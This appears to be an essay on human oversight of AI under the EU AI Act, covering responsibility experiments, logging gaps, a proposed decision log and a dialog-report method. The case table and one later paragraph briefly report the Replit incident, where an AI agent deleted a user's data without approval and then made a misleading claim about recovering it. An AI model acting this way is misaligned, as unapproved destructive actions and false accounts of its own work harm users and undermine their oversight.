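Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do what oversight rules expect of them. He says the rules can also make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. They can also shift blame to that person, who has no means of correcting the algorithm. Green would rather make an agency justify its use of the algorithm, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it relies on either.

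The experiments on wrong AI advice largely support his premise. But the objection applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also sets requirements for accuracy, training data and risk management. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to protect against the risks that remain despite those requirements, so a provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system merely because somebody will check its output.

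Green's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively but does not expressly require anyone to test whether the overseers notice wrong outputs. The catering company could train its recruiters and give them full authority to overrule the software, yet never find out that they miss nine in ten of its errors. Reliance drills would reveal this, and regulators could reasonably ask for the results.

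*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out what an overseer needs to be effective:

- *causal power*, meaning that she can influence the system and its effects
- *access to the relevant facts* about the situation
- *self-control*, so that she can act on her own judgement
- *fitting intentions* for her role.

The Act deals mainly with the overseer's causal power and access to facts. It requires a way to override or stop the system, an overseer with authority, and outputs that she can interpret. It does much less for self-control. A tired or bored overseer may know what she should do and still not do it, and only the provisions on automation bias and "necessary support" clearly address this. The Act says nothing specific about intentions. No law can make a recruiter care about applicants, but her employer can easily give her a reason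 not to, for instance by ranking recruiters by speed, as Cigna did with its doctors. Quotas and scorecards are therefore relevant evidence about oversight, although Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

An overseer can meet all of these conditions and still fail, so they do not refute Green. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the images and could choose any category, but many followed the wrong suggestion. The conditions offer a way to apply his objection to a particular job. If an overseer cannot open the file or change the result, her employer should not count her as a safeguard, and investigators should not treat her as the cause of an error she could not prevent.

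### An experiment on felt responsibility

An overseer's sense of responsibility can depend on how many options the software gives her. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant was now in charge. When the video ended, the screen displayed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

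A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. It left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the remaining actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

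Participants with a single action felt significantly less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and had known less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another on these measures. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The summary reports the same for the AI system, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, so the finding of no difference is less certain.

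The group given one action made the best decisions, while those given two or four did no better than the group given six. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require a human overseer when the safest design gives her nothing to decide. All participants could formally reject the AI's options, but they did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and, following Sterz, argue that it should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

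In the final round, no available action would have prevented the crash, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Having several options may lead people to accept blame for an outcome they could not have changed. To judge whether an overseer had a real alternative, an investigator needs a record of which options the software offered and what each would have done, and should not rely on the overseer's feelings of guilt.

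The experiment is limited because its participants were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake. It measured how responsible they felt, not whether anyone should hold them responsible. Its questions about blame also left out the deployer, whose decisions mattered a great deal in Tempe and at the catering company.

### When one party has the duty and another has the evidence

The rejected applicant would turn to the catering company, because it made the decision, but the company may be unable to explain what happened. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the necessary evidence. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result.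 Different suppliers may hold that information.

The Act only partly closes this gap. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control. If the provider's software sends each CV to another company's language model, the most informative records may be on that company's servers, where neither the provider nor the deployer has to keep them. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The contract will determine whether this includes the logs of one contested decision, so the catering company should ask before it buys the software.

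The catering company's position would be worse if it had told a general-purpose chatbot to score the CVs. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with documentation and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not use its system this way. In that case, the catering company would have to document a system it knows very little about.

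The Act also gives authorities, but not the people affected, access to providers' logs. The rejected applicant could ask a regulator to investigate, or rely on her data protection rights, which the SCHUFA judgment extended to some providers of scores. If she goes to court without the logs, she may face the same difficulty as the three patients whose claims Cigna's system supposedly never handled.

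The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) helps some claimants with this problem. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (*The EU AI Act is being rewritten*, 2026), and it applies to products, including software, that reach the market after that date. If a claimant presents a plausible case against a manufacturer, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

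The Directive's presumption of defect could have changed the argument in a case like the one over Tesla's missing crash data. Judge Bloom refused to declare the car defective because she was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the data wilfully. The presumption does not depend on bad faith, so it would give a manufacturer a strong reason to search its servers properly the first time. According to the Directive's recitals, a court can also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act will not require logging functions in recruitment software or other Annex III systems before December 2027.

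The Directive would not help the rejected applicant, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not a lost salary or discrimination as such. The patient in the insurance case might have a claim if the delay made her nerve damage permanent. But she would have to bring it against the software provider, and the Directive's duty to disclose evidence falls on the defendant. The insurer holds the record of what the reviewer saw and opened, so the patient would have to use national rules on third-party evidence to get it.

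## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI Act leaves open much of what a log should contain. The six disputes from Tempe to Replit help show which omissions matter in practice. The table compares the evidence that became available in each dispute and the finding it supports.

| Case | Record of the AI's output | What the person saw | Evidence of checking | Initial judgement | Who held the record | Role defined beforehand | Finding supported |
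|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Detailed log | The road, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Video of the operator's face | Does not apply | Uber; Volvo's modules held part of it | Yes, with training | Blind following |
| Key Largo crash | Snapshot, recovered after five years | Earlier warnings; the last alert is unclear | The driver's own admission | Does not apply | Tesla; the police had the car's computer | Yes, without training | Blind following; unclear whether Tesla also misled him |
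| Cigna's denials | Not public | Disputed | An average of 1.2 seconds per denial | None known | Cigna | Yes, but the content of a review is disputed | Doctors did not normally read files; no finding on a single denial |
| Uber's dismissals | Withheld | Unknown | One undisputed interview | None known | Uber | On paper | None |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Chat, partly undated, without the model version | The same chat | A failed search, undated | Only the conclusion the lawyer wanted | The lawyer | Yes, by court rules | Both failures together |
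| Replit deletion | Screenshots; no public command log | The agent's messages | A rollback that worked | None known | Replit; the user had screenshots | No | Misleading claim about recovery; none for the deletion |

Nobody recorded an initial judgement in any of the six cases, so nobody can tell whether employees at Cigna and Uber would have reached the same decisions without the software. The missing record matters little for the two crashes, where the drivers had to watch the road and were not weighing advice.

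The most detailed logs did not always lead to the clearest findings. Uber's log of the Tempe crash is precise to a tenth of a second, while some of the screenshots in *Mata* have no date. The evidence still supports a clear finding in both cases because the person's duty was settled in advance and the check was simple. The driver had to watch the road, and the lawyers had to look up the cases. Cigna and its critics, by contrast, still disagree about what a review had to include. An organisation with little money for record-keeping should therefore start by writing down what its reviewers must check.

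In five cases, a company whose conduct was in question held the best record, and in *Mata* the lawyer facing sanctions held it. Several doubts were resolved only because outsiders who had not set out to document an AI system happened to have evidence. These outsiders included a video-streaming service, a court clerk and a police force that had kept a computer for five years.

In the Replit case, the four findings apply only to what Lemkin believed about getting his data back after the agent deleted it. They do not apply to the deletion itself, because he was not relying on any output when it happened. When an agent takes an action, investigators must first ask whether anybody approved it.

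The table probably makes investigations look more successful than they usually are. These disputes became public because a court, an agency or a journalist obtained at least some records.

### Accidents, mass review and long conversations

Investigators of a single accident need synchronised clocks and a record that survives the crash. They can then calculate what an attentive person could have done, as the NTSB did in Tempe.

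In mass review, a single decision leaves little evidence, but thousands of them form a pattern from which investigators can learn more about the process than about any one reviewer. Some people never reach a reviewer. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) compares hiring procedures with different amounts of automation. In the most automated one, the AI ranking alone determines which applicants are eliminated before the interviews, so a log with one entry per human decision would contain nothing about them.

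In a long conversation, the user's requests influence the answers, which then influence the next requests, so there is no single moment of decision. Investigators need the whole conversation, because an excerpt can easily make one side look responsible for an idea that came from the other.

The cases also differ in what the person had to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching better results together than either the person or the AI could alone. The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo had to take over when the system failed, while the reviewers at Cigna and Uber were supposed to detect its errors. Video of a person's eyes is good evidence of whether she was ready to take over, but poor evidence of whether she could recognise a wrong recommendation.

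### Five roles

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight needs explicit assignment and often several people, since someone who checks single outputs may not notice a fault that develops over months. The invented health insurer would need at least five roles:

- The *operator* works with the AI system on each case. At the insurer, this is the claims reviewer.
- The *overseer* checks the system's outputs or intervenes. The reviewer does this for her own claims, and a senior colleague re-examines a sample from the whole department to find recurring errors.
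- The *log custodian* stores the records, controls access and reports gaps. She works outside the claims department and cannot edit entries.
- The *independent auditor* tests whether the log is complete and reads individual entries during an investigation. She does not report to the claims department or the software's provider.
- The *person with authority to suspend the system* can take it out of use immediately, without asking a manager whose targets depend on it.

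A small company could combine some of these roles, but the reviewer should never be the custodian of her own records, and the auditor should hold none of the other roles.

Faas and colleagues describe two conditions for holding an overseer morally responsible. She must understand why the system failed and how someone could have prevented the failure, and she must have caused or contributed to the outcome. The person who can suspend the system can influence the outcome but may know nothing about the system's errors. The insurer should therefore send her the results of the sample checks and agree with her in advance on a threshold at which she must suspend the summaries, such as more than 3 of 200 omitting a finding that affects payment.

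### Fields for a decision log

Most of the fields below correspond to a gap in at least one of the six cases. The second column shortens the relevant question from the original five.

| Field | Question | Who records it | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, output, model version and settings | What did the system produce? | The AI system's software | Provider and custodian | Auditor; provider when it repairs a fault |
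| Actions carried out | What did the system produce? | The payment system or database that receives the command | IT department and custodian | Overseer, auditor |
| The screen, with its warnings and options | What did the software show her? | The claims software | Custodian | Reviewer, auditor |
| Cases that no person saw | What did the software show her? | The software that sorts the cases | Custodian | Overseer, auditor |
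| Files she could open and files she opened | What could she check, and what did she check? | The document server | IT department and custodian | Reviewer, auditor |
| Initial judgement, for a sample of cases | What did she think before the advice? | Reviewer | Custodian | Reviewer, auditor |
| Final decision and reason | What did she think after it? | Reviewer | Claims department and custodian | Reviewer, overseer, auditor, patient |
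| Instructions, training material, quotas and access rights, with dates | Who had the duty and the power to stop the decision? | The manager who issues them | Custodian | All staff, auditor |
| Sample checks, including those that found nothing | Who had the duty and the power to stop the decision? | Overseer | Custodian | Auditor, person who can suspend the system |

The custodian should also send regular hashes of the log to somebody outside the company, so that the insurer cannot secretly rewrite it.

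The reviewer has to write only two of the nine fields herself. Software and managers supply most of the rest, so the log would take her little time, but her employer would learn a great deal about her from it.

### Surveillance

A record of when a reviewer opens each file also shows how fast she works and when she takes a break. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Forty-seven said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would reveal those changes, but not the pressure to meet targets that led to them. Other respondents said colleagues had become depressed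 or less focused.

However, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. Some employees became more careful. Most respondents had five years' experience or less and were describing other people's reactions, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

Research on workplace monitoring is mixed too. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review, reports that monitored employees tend to be less satisfied with their jobs, while the effects on motivation vary and seem most favourable for simple, repetitive tasks. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, found that among 223 employees in China, those monitored more closely performed better. Reviewing claims is repetitive, but the reviewer is there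 to notice unusual cases. Under monitoring, her overall performance could improve while she gets worse at noticing those cases, especially if her employer mainly measures speed.

### Stock reasons

Written reasons seem to be a less intrusive form of evidence, because the reviewer decides what to disclose. Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, with reasons other than that the system gave it. This would make disagreements visible in the patient's file. Such records are already needed, because the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

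But people who must constantly give reasons stop giving real ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million drug warnings that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode between 2015 and 2017. The software required a reason from a menu. In 43 per cent of cases the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the warning. In another 38 per cent the choice was "no overridden reason selected". Doctors rarely typed their own reasons, and 68 per cent of the reasons they did type were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

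Most of these doctors had probably made sensible decisions. Two pharmacists checked 307 overridden warnings against patients' records and judged 79 per cent of the overrides appropriate. But for warnings about new drug allergies, they judged just 43 per cent appropriate (16 of 37). The stock reasons did not help tell the dangerous overrides from the harmless ones. The warnings came from fixed rules, and doctors treating inpatients received more than three for every drug they ordered. A reviewer who receives fewer and better warnings might therefore take more care over her reasons.

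A stock phrase is more useful if investigators can check it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, the most common reason given for overriding was "will monitor as recommended", at 44 per cent. An auditor can check this by looking for the blood test or appointment that should have followed. At the insurer, "letter confirms no weakness" is a better menu option than "reviewed", because an auditor can compare it with the letter.

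Rules about when officials must give reasons can also influence their decisions. Privacy International, a campaign group, describes a tool that recommends immigration actions to officials at Britain's Home Office, who must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office, quoted by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, replies that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for how often they do either. Both accounts can be true, and a busy official would still find it easier to accept. An employer can avoid this imbalance by requiring the same explanation for both choices.

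### Fear of blame

A reviewer who expects an investigation may open every attachment to make the log look good, without reading any of them properly. She may also agree with the AI because its recommendation gives her an excuse if the decision turns out to be wrong.

An experiment suggests that the excuse might work. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 2,808 people a story about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The versions differed in whether an AI system recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and in whether the doctor followed the advice. Participants judged on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

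| Dose the patient received | American participants' rating if the AI had recommended it | Rating if the AI had advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the doctor's rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. The 248 German doctors in the study also rated the unusual dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but German laypeople rated it almost the same either way. Tacconelli and colleagues measured how people judge a fictional doctor, not whether real doctors defer to AI to protect themselves.

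Evidence from doctors is less alarming. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not consider. Reviewers who had only the AI's summary would find it much harder to defend a disagreement.

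### Sampling, restricted access and protected reports

If the software asks for a written reason after three random decisions a day instead of all 60, the reviewer has time to write something specific. Such samples are good enough for finding patterns in mass review, but they rarely help to explain a single accident. Similarly, a random 2 per cent sample of initial judgements has only a 2 per cent chance of including the claim that later ends up in court. The insurer should therefore store the automatic fields for every claim and use samples for what reviewers have to write themselves.

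Restricted access is the best protection against surveillance. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit the use of accountability records for monitoring workers. Only 18 per cent of their respondents saw the reuse of such data as a concern, so employers may not think of these limits themselves. At the insurer, line managers could receive totals for the whole department. The custodian would open individual entries only for the sample checks or a defined investigation, and would record each access. Somebody must still look at the log regularly, or it will end up like Uber's unwatched camera footage. Employers can't promise that entries will stay private, because a court may demand them.

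Aviation offers a model for encouraging people to admit mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

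The insurer could similarly promise not to discipline a reviewer who promptly reports that she approved a denial without reading the letter. The patient would get a corrected decision sooner, and the company would learn about a problem that might never appear in its samples. The insurer should still keep the log entry intact, because the patient may need it as evidence. Protecting someone who repeatedly reports the same deliberate shortcut would be unwise.

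### When AI shapes a judgement throughout

All these fields assume that investigators can separate the AI's output from the person's decision. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that this separation often disappears in long collaborations, and calls this *contribution dissolution*. One person may write every sentence of a text after an AI system has suggested its central idea, while another may have the system write most of a text from a plan that was entirely her own. Judged by the finished texts alone, the second person would seem more dependent on AI, and both would give the same answer if asked whether they had used it.

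A record of the conversation can reveal more about each side's influence. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) divides the goals in 638 real conversations into specific requirements and traces where these came from. The AI models contributed 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping of the goals, but substantially more of the detailed requirements. When users saw such an analysis of their own work, their estimates of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their own contribution. That is plausible, but some users may have deferred to the analysis, which would again be automation bias.

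Ye accepts that such traces are useful evidence but denies that they can settle who is accountable. A trace may show that an objection in a reviewer's report on a scientific paper came from a language model, but not whether the reviewer understood the objection, agreed with it and could defend it, or whether the journal allowed her to delegate that part of the work. Those questions depend on what she did with the suggestion and on the duties of her role.

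The proposed remedy is to identify the judgements that somebody must take responsibility for. For each one, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. In a scientific review, these judgements could include the assessment of a paper's originality and the final recommendation. An organisation would not need to keep every prompt for this purpose.

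*Mata* supports the argument, because the lawyers' signatures settled who had to answer for the invented cases without anyone calculating how much of the text ChatGPT wrote. But a signature can put the blame on the wrong person. In version B of the insurance case, the reviewer could have sincerely explained and endorsed the denial, even though she could not open the letter that contradicted it. If the insurer made her the owner of that judgement, she would become a moral crumple zone. An owner therefore needs access to the evidence and the power to change the result, and investigators need records showing whether the owner had both.

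Ye also warns that people may hide their use of AI if they would lose professional credit by disclosing it. Journalists in a study of Chinese newsrooms were often reluctant to discuss their use because colleagues might think they were lazy. Such fears are another reason to protect honest reports. Ye illustrates the proposal with peer review and journalism but has not tested it in an organisation.

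### Reports that reconstruct a dialogue

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a *dialog report*, a short account of which decisions in a finished research conversation came from the person and which from the AI. The procedure works as follows:

1. The person chooses the report's audience, tone and level of privacy.
2. The author of the report numbers the messages that contributed something of substance, and quotes the person's words exactly.
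3. A *correction ledger* counts the messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. It counts corrections in both directions, from person to AI and from AI to person.
4. The report identifies *inflection points*, meaning messages without which the next answer would have been different. For each one, it gives the decisive quotation, the contribution of each side and what the AI could have done better.
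5. The person confirms how the report classifies doubtful cases.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Eigner and colleagues give no overall percentage for the AI's contribution. They argue that a single conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and the author's final approval have no common unit. Leaving out the percentage is better for an investigation, because a lawyer who wrote 90 per cent of a brief may still have relied on AI for the one false citation that matters.

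If the ledger records no corrections from the person, the AI may have been right throughout or she may not have checked anything, and the two conversations could look identical. The report also omits whatever happened outside the chat, such as Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese*.

Inflection points require particular caution because each one is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Reading a transcript can suggest that a message changed the AI's next answer, but to test this, engineers would have to replay the conversation several times without that message. In an investigation, the auditor should choose the tone and level of privacy, since the person whose conduct is at issue has an interest in both.

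Eigner and colleagues ran their mathematics-checking software on a small example but did not produce a dialog report for it. They also have not measured how often two people would identify the same inflection points in one conversation. Until someone measures this, investigators can use such a report as an index to a long transcript and check the messages it points to against the original log.
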